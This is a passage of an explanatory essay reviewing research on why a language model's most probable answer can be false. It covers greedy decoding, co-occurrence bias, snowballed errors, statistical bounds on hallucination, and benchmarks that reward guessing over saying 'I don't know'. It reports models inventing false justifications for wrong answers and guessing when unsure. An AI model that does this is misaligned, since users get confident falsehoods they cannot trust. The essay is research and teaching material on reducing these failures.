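Greedy decoding picks "John" and cannot go back, so it answers "John Hill" although "Mary Stone" is the more probable name. If Mary Stone designed the bridge, this answer is false even though the model assigned the true name the highest probability. Lowering the temperature makes the correct answer less likely, as sampling gives "Mary Stone" 36% of the time at $T=1$ but only about 12% of the time at $T=0.2$.

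An obvious remedy would be to search for the most probable text instead of choosing one token at a time. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, did this for a system that translated English into German. There were far too many possible translations to score them all, so their program abandoned any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one it had found. This could not discard the most probable translation, because each further token multiplies the probability by a number below 1 and so can only lower it.

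They compared this exact search with greedy decoding and with beam search, which here keeps the ten most promising partial translations at each step. The last column shows BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Missed the most probable text | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
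| Beam search | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the 2,169 sentences, the most probable translation was no text at all, only the marker that ends the output. This can happen because every token lowers a translation's overall probability. A good translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has an overall probability of about 0.012. If the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.02 at the first step, the empty translation is more probable. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, the empty translation was almost always the most probable. With a larger system, it was still the most probable for 25.8% of sentences.

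These percentages may not hold for current chatbots, which have had much further training. An empty translation also makes no claim, so it is not a hallucination. But greedy decoding translated far better than exact search even though it usually missed the most probable text, so the most probable text is not necessarily the model's best answer. For replies of any length, premise 1 is safe only if "ranks highest" refers to each token in turn.

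Differences in wording cause a separate problem. Suppose a model gives three wordings of the true answer a probability of 0.2 each and the only wording of a false answer 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is spread thinly over many other strings. The model gives the true meaning twice as much probability as the false one, but the false wording ranks first. If each wording starts with a different token, and that token settles the rest, the results are:

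| Temperature | True answer, in any wording | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 72% |
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% |

Greedy decoding was the most accurate way to guess in the earlier example because each of the three single-token answers had only one wording. It loses that advantage here, where an answer can have several wordings.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named this effect and illustrated it with the question of which North American nation has the most people. The language model GPT-3 gives the answer "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada" because few people write it that way. Holtzman and colleagues focused on multiple-choice tests, in which a program scores fixed wordings. They think that a model writing freely will usually give a valid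 answer if most of the probability goes to valid wordings. This is true for sampling at $T=1$, but not always for greedy decoding, as the table shows.

They tried to correct for wording by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt. This raised the largest GPT-3 model's score from 61.0% to 66.7% on a test of common sense, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on a set of easy science questions. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between wordings cannot affect the choice if all the other strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. In the example above, the false wording leads any one true wording by 0.1 and the other strings have a total probability of 0.5, so competition can decide the result. Competition probably matters less for a date, which has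 few wordings, than for an explanation, which has many.

### Kang and Choi's test of co-occurrence

Premise 2 is almost trivially true if it means only that training shapes the ranking. Kang and Choi tested a more specific hypothesis, that models tend to complete a statement with a word that often appears in the same documents as the statement's subject, even when another word is correct. They call this co-occurrence bias.

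Their facts came from LAMA, a public collection for testing what language models have learned. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Canada, capital and Ottawa. A template turns the fact into an unfinished sentence, "The capital of Canada is", and the model scores a point if it ranks the right word first. The facts cover 41 relations, including places of birth and owners of companies.

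Kang and Choi tested GPT-Neo in three sizes and the larger GPT-J, open alternatives to GPT-3 released in 2021. Because the models' training data, the Pile, was a public 800-gigabyte collection of text, Kang and Choi could count the documents in it that mention both a subject and a possible answer.

All the models did worse on facts whose right answer seldom appeared in documents about the subject. Larger models got more facts right overall, but the pattern remained. It also remained after Kang and Choi trained the models further on 70% of the facts. Even on the facts used in this extra training, the models did worse when the subject and answer rarely appeared together in the Pile.

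For comparison, they tried a rule that uses no language model and picks the candidate that appears in the most documents with the subject. When it chose only among words that answer some question of the same type, it got about 60% of the facts right, which was as good as GPT-J. Co-occurrence is therefore often a useful guide to the truth, which helps explain why a model would learn to rely on it.

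The next table lists five of GPT-J's failures. The numbers in brackets show how many documents in the Pile mention both the subject and the answer.

| Unfinished sentence | Right answer | GPT-J's top-ranked answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| La Promesse was created in | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Tim Mitchell was born in | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
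| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Were Ilu is located in | Ethiopia (129) | Israel (254) |

The Bell Labs case supports premise 3 particularly well. A document can mention Bell Labs and Google without any claim that one owns the other. A biography of Ken Thompson, for example, would mention both because he worked at both. Thousands of accurate documents like this could lead a model to a false answer. The Tim Mitchell case is weaker because several people have that name and the sentence does not specify which one.

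Kang and Choi's paper also has a figure, captioned as a hypothetical example, in which a model names Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears with "Canada" in 246 documents and "Ottawa" in only 19. The counts are the same as those for Tim Mitchell, and the real count for Ottawa must be far higher. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, nevertheless cite the Toronto answer as something language models do. Bell Labs is a better example to repeat, because GPT-J did rank Google first.

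### How much co-occurrence explains

In 38% of GPT-J's failures, the word it produced appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. Kang and Choi also grouped the failures by how often the right answer appeared in documents about the subject. The share of failures with this pattern was 0% in the group where the right answer appeared in practically all of those documents, and 95% in the group where it was rarest, appearing in about 1% of them on average.

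Part of this rise comes from the measure itself. When the right answer appears in hardly any documents about the subject, almost any plausible wrong answer will appear in more, but none can if the right answer appears in all of them. The 95% therefore does not show that co-occurrence caused nearly all the failures in the rarest group.

Another of their figures is more persuasive. In the rarest group, the words GPT-J predicted appeared in 26% of the subject's documents on average, compared with about 1% for the right answers. Wrong words picked at random would probably have averaged much less. However, common words such as "London" and "France" appear alongside many subjects, so GPT-J's predictions may partly reflect a general bias towards common words.

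In the other 62% of failures, the right answer appeared with the subject in at least as many documents as GPT-J's answer did. Averaged over all failures, right answers appeared in 46% of the documents that mentioned the subject, and GPT-J's answers in 35%. Something other than a simple count must explain most of the errors. The count is also crude, because two words in the same document can be thousands of words apart, and correlation does not establish causation.

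The five failures in the table may not match what GPT-J would write under greedy decoding, because Kang and Choi considered only words that correctly complete some sentence of the same type. For "Bell Labs is owned by", these would be the names of owners. Without that restriction, GPT-J's most probable next word might have been "the". The result still shows that GPT-J ranked "Google" above "Nokia" as the next word, and no positive temperature can reverse that order.

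Kang and Choi also tested GPT-3.5 and two versions of ChatGPT, one of them running GPT-4, on a subset of the facts. Accuracy again fell as co-occurrence fell. OpenAI had not trained these models on the Pile, so the researchers used co-occurrence counts from the Pile as a stand-in. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones tested, so the results do not show how strong the bias is today.

### A controlled test on newer models

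Zhang, Li and Wu avoided the problem of unknown training data by writing some of their own. They made up names for countries and their capitals, and made each capital famous for a real animal, so that no model could already know the facts. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and Copperton is famous for lions. They then trained Llama 3 and Gemma, two families of open-weight models, on one of two versions of the facts.

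The first version contained plain statements, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", in ten phrasings. The second gave the same facts indirectly. A passage might assign a colour to each of several cities and then identify the capital of Andoria by Copperton's colour. The country's name then appears with several cities equally often, so a model cannot find the capital by counting how often words appear together.

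After training on the plain statements, the models gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after the same words without "not". They also gave it a much higher probability than other cities. At low temperature, a model would therefore probably complete the negated sentence with "Copperton", making it false, although Zhang, Li and Wu measured probabilities rather than finished sentences.

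The table gives scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The last column is for questions that combine two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for.

| Training text | Simple questions | Multiple choice | Two facts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 100% | 58.2% | 38.8% |
| Indirect statements | 100% | 98.8% | 92.5% |

A perfect score on simple questions can therefore hide how little a model has learned. The problem also occurred in a large model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which scored only 42.5% on multiple choice after training on plain statements but 100% after training on indirect ones. Because the researchers controlled the training text, this is better evidence of causation than a correlation would be. But they added only 20 pairs of facts to models that had already finished their main training. A model trained on a real fact in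 thousands of different contexts may well learn it properly.

### Complete answers under greedy decoding

Kang and Liu asked models for the full forms of 192 financial acronyms. The models wrote complete answers with greedy decoding, which fills a gap left by tests where models ranked a restricted list of words. GPT-4 got 82.5% right, and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 got 74.8%. The Llama model expanded "PPI" as "Personal Protection Insurance", though in finance it normally stands for "producer price index".

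One of the errors Kang and Liu feature is doubtful. They marked GPT-4 wrong for expanding "TIF" as "Time in Force" because their answer key had "Tax Increment Financing". But brokers also use TIF for "time in force", which is how long an order to buy or sell shares remains active. The true error rate may therefore be somewhat lower than the published one.

The Llama chat model answered all 560 of their questions about the highest or lowest price of a share on a given day, but got no price exactly right, even though all the dates fell within the period its training data covered. GPT-4, also with greedy decoding, declined all of them, so a model's top-ranked completion can be a refusal rather than an invented answer.

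### Early errors that later text defends

The ranking of possible continuations changes as a model writes, so one false statement can make other false statements the most probable. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed this in ChatGPT and GPT-4, mostly with greedy decoding. They asked 500 questions of each of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of one-way flights connects two cities.

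GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time, before any working. It got 83% of the questions wrong, and then gave false reasons for its answers. For example, it answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave the reason that 13 × 745 = 9,677. The product is 9,685, and 9,677 is prime. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

Across the three kinds of question, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false explanations as wrong when shown the claims in a new session, and ChatGPT identified 67%. Zhang, Press and colleagues call these errors snowballed hallucinations. The same model can rank the truth first when the question comes alone but a falsehood first when it follows an earlier mistake. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers the explanation that wrong text in the prompt strengthens the learned association with further wrong text.

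The 83% error rate is a poor measure of GPT-4's general accuracy, because every question of a given kind had the same right answer. All 500 numbers were prime, for instance, so "Yes" was always correct. Only about 11% of whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the range used in the test, are prime, so "No" is usually right for a number picked at random from that range. GPT-4's tendency to begin with "No" may reflect a pattern of this kind, which usually holds but failed for every number in the test.

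Changing the temperature hardly helped. GPT-4's error rate was 83.4% at a temperature of 0 and 81.7% at 0.9. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced the error rate to 3.9%, because the model then worked through the problem before answering. Many newer models do this by default, so they should make this kind of error much less often.

### How often a falsehood repeats

The last part of the conclusion, that a low temperature repeats the falsehood, follows almost automatically at temperature zero, apart from small variations introduced by servers. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for false answers that also persist under random sampling. Whenever a model's greedy answer was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at $T=0.5$. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning.

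They tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion on science and trivia questions. As the models grew, errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' mistakes, and asking again does not expose them.

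The choice of temperature affects how many errors count as self-consistent. Suppose a model gives a false answer a probability of 0.8 at $T=1$ and the true answer 0.2. The chance that 15 samples are all false is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
T=1: &\quad 0.8^{15} \approx 0.04\\
T=0.5: &\quad \left(\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2}\right)^{15} \approx 0.40
\end{aligned}
$$

An error can therefore pass the test at $T=0.5$ even when the model assigned the true answer a reasonable probability at $T=1$. *HACK* (2025) found the same tendency in Mistral's models, where more hallucinations counted as certain at $T=0.5$ than at $T=1$.

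Tan and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made a self-consistent error. If misconceptions common in web text caused most self-consistent errors, different models should share them more often. The larger model presumably knew some of the answers, which would reduce the overlap. Even so, the figure suggests that many of these errors depend on how a particular model learned, and not only on its training text. This does not refute premise 2, but it counts against the idea that models mostly repeat popular myths.

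### Whether a good enough model would rank the truth first

Low temperature is the right setting for facts that a model has learned well, such as the capital of France, because the model ranks the true answer first. But even a good model has no basis for ranking the truth first when a fact, such as the birthday of a private person, is not in the training text and cannot be worked out from it. For such facts, the best a model can do is rank "I don't know" first.

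Whether a model answers a question correctly can also depend on the text around the question. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly every time, under both greedy decoding and random sampling. They then put other text before each question and looked for wrong greedy answers. One version was a polite request for help with a big school project, written in the style of a child. It contained nothing false and did not mention the subject of the question.

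Some of the answers became false, and the model often gave them a high probability. Simhi and colleagues tested models from the Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, and set the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from false ones. Between 10% and 40% of the false answers were above this threshold, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. The false answers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model were at least as certain as those of the 9-billion-parameter one.

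Their other version is less convincing. In it, a student called Bob only needs to pass a test, and guessing is better than leaving a blank. A model that continues this text with a wrong answer might be plausibly imitating Bob. The school-project version is fairer, and it shows that a model can rank the truth first for one prompt and a falsehood first for another with the same question.

There is also a mathematical limit on how good a model can be, even at the simple task of copying a string of zeros and ones. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a transformer, the design behind most language models, can confidently copy one such string however long it grows, there must be another long string that it copies wrongly under greedy decoding. The proof covers transformers with most of the common methods for tracking token order.

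The most probable completion can be false because two long inputs that differ in only one place can have almost the same effect on a model. Suppose a model confidently copies a long row of zeros. If the last zero is changed to a one, the model's probabilities hardly change, so zero is still the most probable final digit. The copy then contradicts its source, so it would be an intrinsic hallucination. Veličković and colleagues saw this tendency in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, although the results were noisy. Random sampling would not help either, because a confident model would most likely still produce the wrong string.

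The proof concerns long rows of zeros, which are very different from questions about Bell Labs, and it does not establish how often a model will get an ordinary fact wrong. A model could also avoid this particular error by using a separate program to copy the string. But no transformer covered by the proof can, on its own, rank the right continuation first for every possible input.

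## Why training can make a false answer the most probable one

The copying proof concerns what a transformer can compute, but a model can also rank a false answer first simply because its training text didn't give it the right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

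They argue that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would lead to answers like these even if every sentence in the training text were true, and that such answers persist afterwards because developers score models in a way that rewards guessing. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

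### Judging text and generating it

A writer who produces only valid text must be able, in effect, to tell valid text from invalid. Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem by using a language model as a judge. They imagine a test in which half the texts are valid ones, drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. The model accepts a text if it gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem relates two error rates:

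$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability of an error when the model samples at $T=1$, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of test texts that the model misclassifies. The number of valid texts, $|\mathcal{V}|$, is usually small compared with $|\mathcal{E}|$. The last term, $\delta$, is a rough measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the texts the model accepts.

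The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. Each error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates any error it wrongly accepts with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice as much. Valid texts that the model wrongly rejects contribute to the error rate less directly. If $\delta$ is small, the model gives rejected texts about as much total probability as the training distribution does. Each rejected valid text can receive a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and all of them together at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest must go to errors.

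Birthdays make a good test of the formula. Suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday, has learned always to answer with a date, and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and the model rejects every date, including the right one. It misjudges all of the valid half of the test and none of the other half, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.5. Since it accepts nothing, $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then:

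$$2 \times 0.5 - \frac{1}{364} - 0 \approx 0.997$$

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 0.997.

The theorem holds for any model, but it is informative only when $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small after pretraining. If a model gave the accepted texts too much probability overall, scaling their probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training tends to reduce $\delta$. Later training may increase it again, and they think it should, because a model that rarely errs on unlearnable facts cannot have a small $\delta$.

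Missing information is only one cause of misjudgement. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK"; the correct answer is 1. Kalai and colleagues class this as an intrinsic hallucination because the answer contradicts the user's own text. The model had all the information it needed, but it processes text as tokens rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

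### Facts that appear only once

Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many documents give it. To estimate how often a question will concern a fact missing from the training text, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, called the singleton rate $\text{sr}$, estimates how often the next question will concern a fact missing from the training text.

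For facts that follow no pattern, so that knowing one birthday does not help with another, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

$N$ is the number of training examples, and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues explain informally that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The corrections matter when $N$ is small. With a singleton rate of 20% and $\delta=0$, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% for a million examples, but about 19% for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method with an error rate close to the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher bound.

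In the informal version, the once-seen facts serve only to estimate how common unseen facts are. A model could memorise every once-seen fact and still err on facts it had never seen. The percentage is a share of examples, not of distinct facts. If eight documents give Einstein's birthday and two obituaries each give a different stranger's, two of the three facts appear once, but the singleton rate is 2 in 10.

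The result extends an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) showed that a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate close to the fraction of facts that appear only once in its training data, but the theorem did not account for prompts or "I don't know" responses. The paper's example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well should give such sentences a reasonable probability, because people write them, but nearly all the ones it could make up would be false. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, about half of those a calibrated model generates will be false.

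Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent references to articles, since most articles appear in several places, including their authors' web pages. Models were nevertheless notorious for inventing references, which must have other causes, such as limited capacity. Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical argument that a model must hallucinate when it has a source document, because a program could check the output against the source and filter out the mistakes. Their theorem therefore helps to explain extrinsic hallucination in the training-data sense, but not why a summary gets a date wrong.

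### What the bounds imply for greedy decoding

Both theorems concern a model that samples from its own distribution. Greedy decoding replaces that distribution with one that gives the top answer a probability of 1. The inequality still holds for the new distribution, but it no longer gives a useful lower bound on the error rate. Suppose greedy decoding gives the right birthday for a fraction $a$ of people. The only accepted answers are the model's own, which have a total probability of 1 under the model and $a$ under the training distribution. So $\delta$ is $1-a$, which is also the error rate, and the right-hand side of the inequality is zero or slightly negative.

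Greedy decoding can still produce false answers. When a model has no information about a person's birthday, greedy decoding is correct about one time in 365, the same rate as random sampling.

Sampling and greedy decoding can give very different results, however, once "I don't know" is a possible answer. Suppose a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 10% when it has never seen a person's birthday, and spreads the other 90% evenly over the dates. Sampling at $T=1$ then produces a date 90% of the time, and that date is nearly always false. Greedy decoding always produces "I don't know", because no single date has a probability close to 10%. A calibrated model can therefore hallucinate as often as the theorem requires when it samples, but not at all on these questions at temperature zero.

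The benefit disappears if "I don't know" is rarer. If answers begin with the day of the month, and the day is one token, each of the first 28 days has the combined probability of the 12 dates it can start. "I don't know" needs a probability of about 3% to beat them at the first token. If it has only 2%, greedy decoding gives a false date almost every time. Pretraining text probably favours this outcome, since few documents raise a question about someone's birthday and then say that the writer doesn't know the answer.

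The argument directly covers greedy decoding for trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and predict each word from only the previous two. Kalai and colleagues give the example of completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", where the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". The model uses only "out of" in both cases, so greedy decoding picks the same ending twice and is wrong once, and no temperature brings the error rate below one half.

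Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could escape hallucination by giving up calibration, as greedy decoding does. They use Kalai and Vempala's original framework, which has no prompts, and assume that true statements are rare and that a model cannot tell which unseen statements are true. They say a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training text. If the model spreads that probability widely, most of it falls on false statements, and if it puts it all on one statement, that statement is almost certainly false. With at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, a single unseen statement has at least a 99.9% chance of being false.

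Greedy decoding is an extreme case of concentrating, so this result comes closer to covering it than the earlier theorems do. The result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. But a model that has learned arithmetic can correctly answer a sum it has never seen, and Das and Srivastava accept that their framework defines truth only by what the source of the training text contains. They experimented with very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and judges decided whether each generated text could pass as a review. The rate of new text closely tracked the rate of failures, but this task is very different from answering questions about the world, as a chatbot does.

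### Scoring that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests work against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

If a wrong answer costs $k$ points and the model is right with probability $p$, the expected score of a guess is $p - k(1-p)$. For a model that is 30% confident, the results are:

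| Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess | Score for "I don't know" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | Guess |
| 1 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | 0 | Abstain |
| 3 | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | 0 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.3 − 6.3 = −6.0 | 0 | Abstain |

If the penalty for a wrong answer is $t/(1-t)$, guessing is worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, 3 sets it at 75%, and 9 sets it at 90%. (The 2025 version of the paper mistakenly gives the penalty for 75% as 2, and the 2026 version corrects it to 3.) At 30% confidence, even a penalty of 0.5 would make abstaining the better choice.

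OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The last two rows below are derived from the published figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, share of attempted | 46% | 24% |
| Score per 100 questions if a wrong answer costs 1 | −4 | −51 |

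o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than the other model, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer subtracts one point, o4-mini scores far lower. Both scores are then negative, so a model that declined every question would score higher than either.

The table doesn't show whether o4-mini knows more or only guesses more. Kalai and colleagues settled this in the 2026 version by rerunning the test. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. They then added an instruction saying that only right answers would count, so the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini now answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. It had scored lower before because it abstained more, not because it knew less. The extra guesses raised its right answers by about 6 percentage points and its wrong ones by about 56, so abstaining had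 been the better choice on most of those questions.

This doesn't prove that scoring caused o4-mini to guess, since the two models differ in many other ways. A training experiment is better evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" while training two small models on medical multiple-choice questions. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41% of questions and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, though it also gave somewhat fewer right answers. The other model, Granite-3.3-2B, went from never abstaining to always abstaining as the reward rose from −0.5 to 0.3.

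The method failed on open-ended questions, mainly because the models said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it. This fits the birthday calculation, since a better reward alone is not enough to make an answer the most probable one when it starts with almost no probability.

### Whether benchmarks have changed

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors scores 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may score below a hallucination.

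They recommend changing the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests, because developers pay most attention to the main ones. They also propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an "open rubric". The 2026 paper tests how this affects a developer's choices. It uses a simple safeguard that asks a model the same question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard reduced accuracy on SimpleQA from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the rule and wrong answers carried a penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.55. When the stated rule had no penalty, a version that picked the better of the two answers raised accuracy from 71% to 73%.

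GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern, but the models did not adjust well to high stakes. When the question included a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

Benchmarks have changed only slightly since the first version of the paper. In September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* found that four dominant benchmarks still gave no reward for abstention. It also notes that a blind guess has a real chance of success on multiple-choice tests, but guessing on open questions helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. It adds that some training methods compute their rewards in the same way, giving zero to any answer to a mathematics problem that does not match the expected number. The scoring then affects the model's probabilities directly,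 not only through a developer's choice of which model to release.

Tests of agents, models that carry out tasks with software, have a similar flaw. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a database task in AgentBench that checks only the final state of a table, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that verified it first. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, an agent that uses extra steps for checking may reach the step limit and score nothing.

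Some newer evaluations do penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that search a company's documents before answering, and deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only at a confidence of 80% or more. It does not disclose this rule to the products. Kalai and colleagues would object that a product cannot adapt to an undisclosed penalty. But they accept that real users rarely state a confidence threshold either, so a hidden rule is closer to ordinary use, even if the choice of 4 is somewhat arbitrary.

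### When the model has seen the fact

The simplest reason for a false top answer is a missing fact, but a model can also rank a false answer above the true one when its training text contained the truth. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a common association can outweigh part of a prompt. Asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model named Kim Jong Un, as though the word "singer" were not there. Qwen's chat model named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, as a famous African researcher in machine learning. Overshadowing concerns which words of the prompt affect the answer, unlike co-occurrence bias, which concerns how often an answer appears with the subject.

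To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial data made of randomly chosen tokens. They illustrate the design with "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". The two phrases share a word, one is far more common, and a model in which "New Year" overshadows the rarer phrase would write "Happy Groundhog Year". The relative hallucination rate $R$ is how often the model gives the common ending where the rare one is right, divided by how often it gives the common ending where that is right. They found that:

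$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

$P$ is the number of training examples of the common pattern for each example of the rare one, and $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of $P$ adds the same amount to $R$, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 adds as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. Formulas of the same form hold for model size and for how short the distinguishing words are relative to the whole prompt. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since a logarithm grows without limit and turns negative when $P$ is below $P_c$.

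Zhang and colleagues then used the formulas to predict hallucination rates in existing models that they trained further on invented facts in ordinary language. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, or four percentage points for a rate of 50%. $R$ can rise with model size even though larger models usually get more facts right, because it measures confusion between a common and a rare pattern, not overall accuracy. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in today's much larger ones.

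Much of the overshadowed information seems to survive in the model. On one set of questions about time, Llama 2 7B got 41.4% right with greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 65.0% without further training by comparing the model's probabilities with and without the overshadowed words, then favouring tokens that depended on those words. So on at least 23.6% of the questions, greedy decoding gave a wrong answer even though the model's own probabilities contained enough information to find the right one.

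Simhi and colleagues distinguish ignorance, where the model does not have the right answer, from error, where it has the answer but gives a false one anyway. The school-project request caused errors by turning reliable answers into wrong ones. Even if a fact was in the training text, a false answer may come from ignorance, because the model may not have learned the fact. The Bengio answer could be either, since Qwen's model may not have learned of any African researcher who fitted. GPT-4o made a clearer error on a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment in which the cat is already dead when it goes into the box. It correctly gave the cat no chance of being alive when the question was short, but a 50% chance when a longer description surrounded the word "dead".

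The theorems of Kalai and colleagues about unseen facts concern ignorance, for which "I don't know" is the right answer. When a model makes an error even though it could have answered correctly, "I don't know" is only the second-best answer. Such errors are also harder to discourage with a scoring rule, because a penalty makes a model abstain when it is unsure, and a model that has in effect overlooked the word "dead" may not be unsure.

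### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can avoid hallucination altogether. Their proof treats a model as a computer program that gives one output for each input, and truth as a function that assigns one right output to each input. Given numbered lists of all the models and all the questions, one can define the truth so that the right answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the right answer to the second differs from the first two models' answers, and so on. Every model is then wrong about infinitely many questions.

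The proof is sound, but it relies on a truth constructed for the purpose. It shows that no model can be right about every possible world, but gives no estimate of how often a model will be wrong about birthdays or share prices in the real world. It also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination wherever the constructed truth has some other answer.

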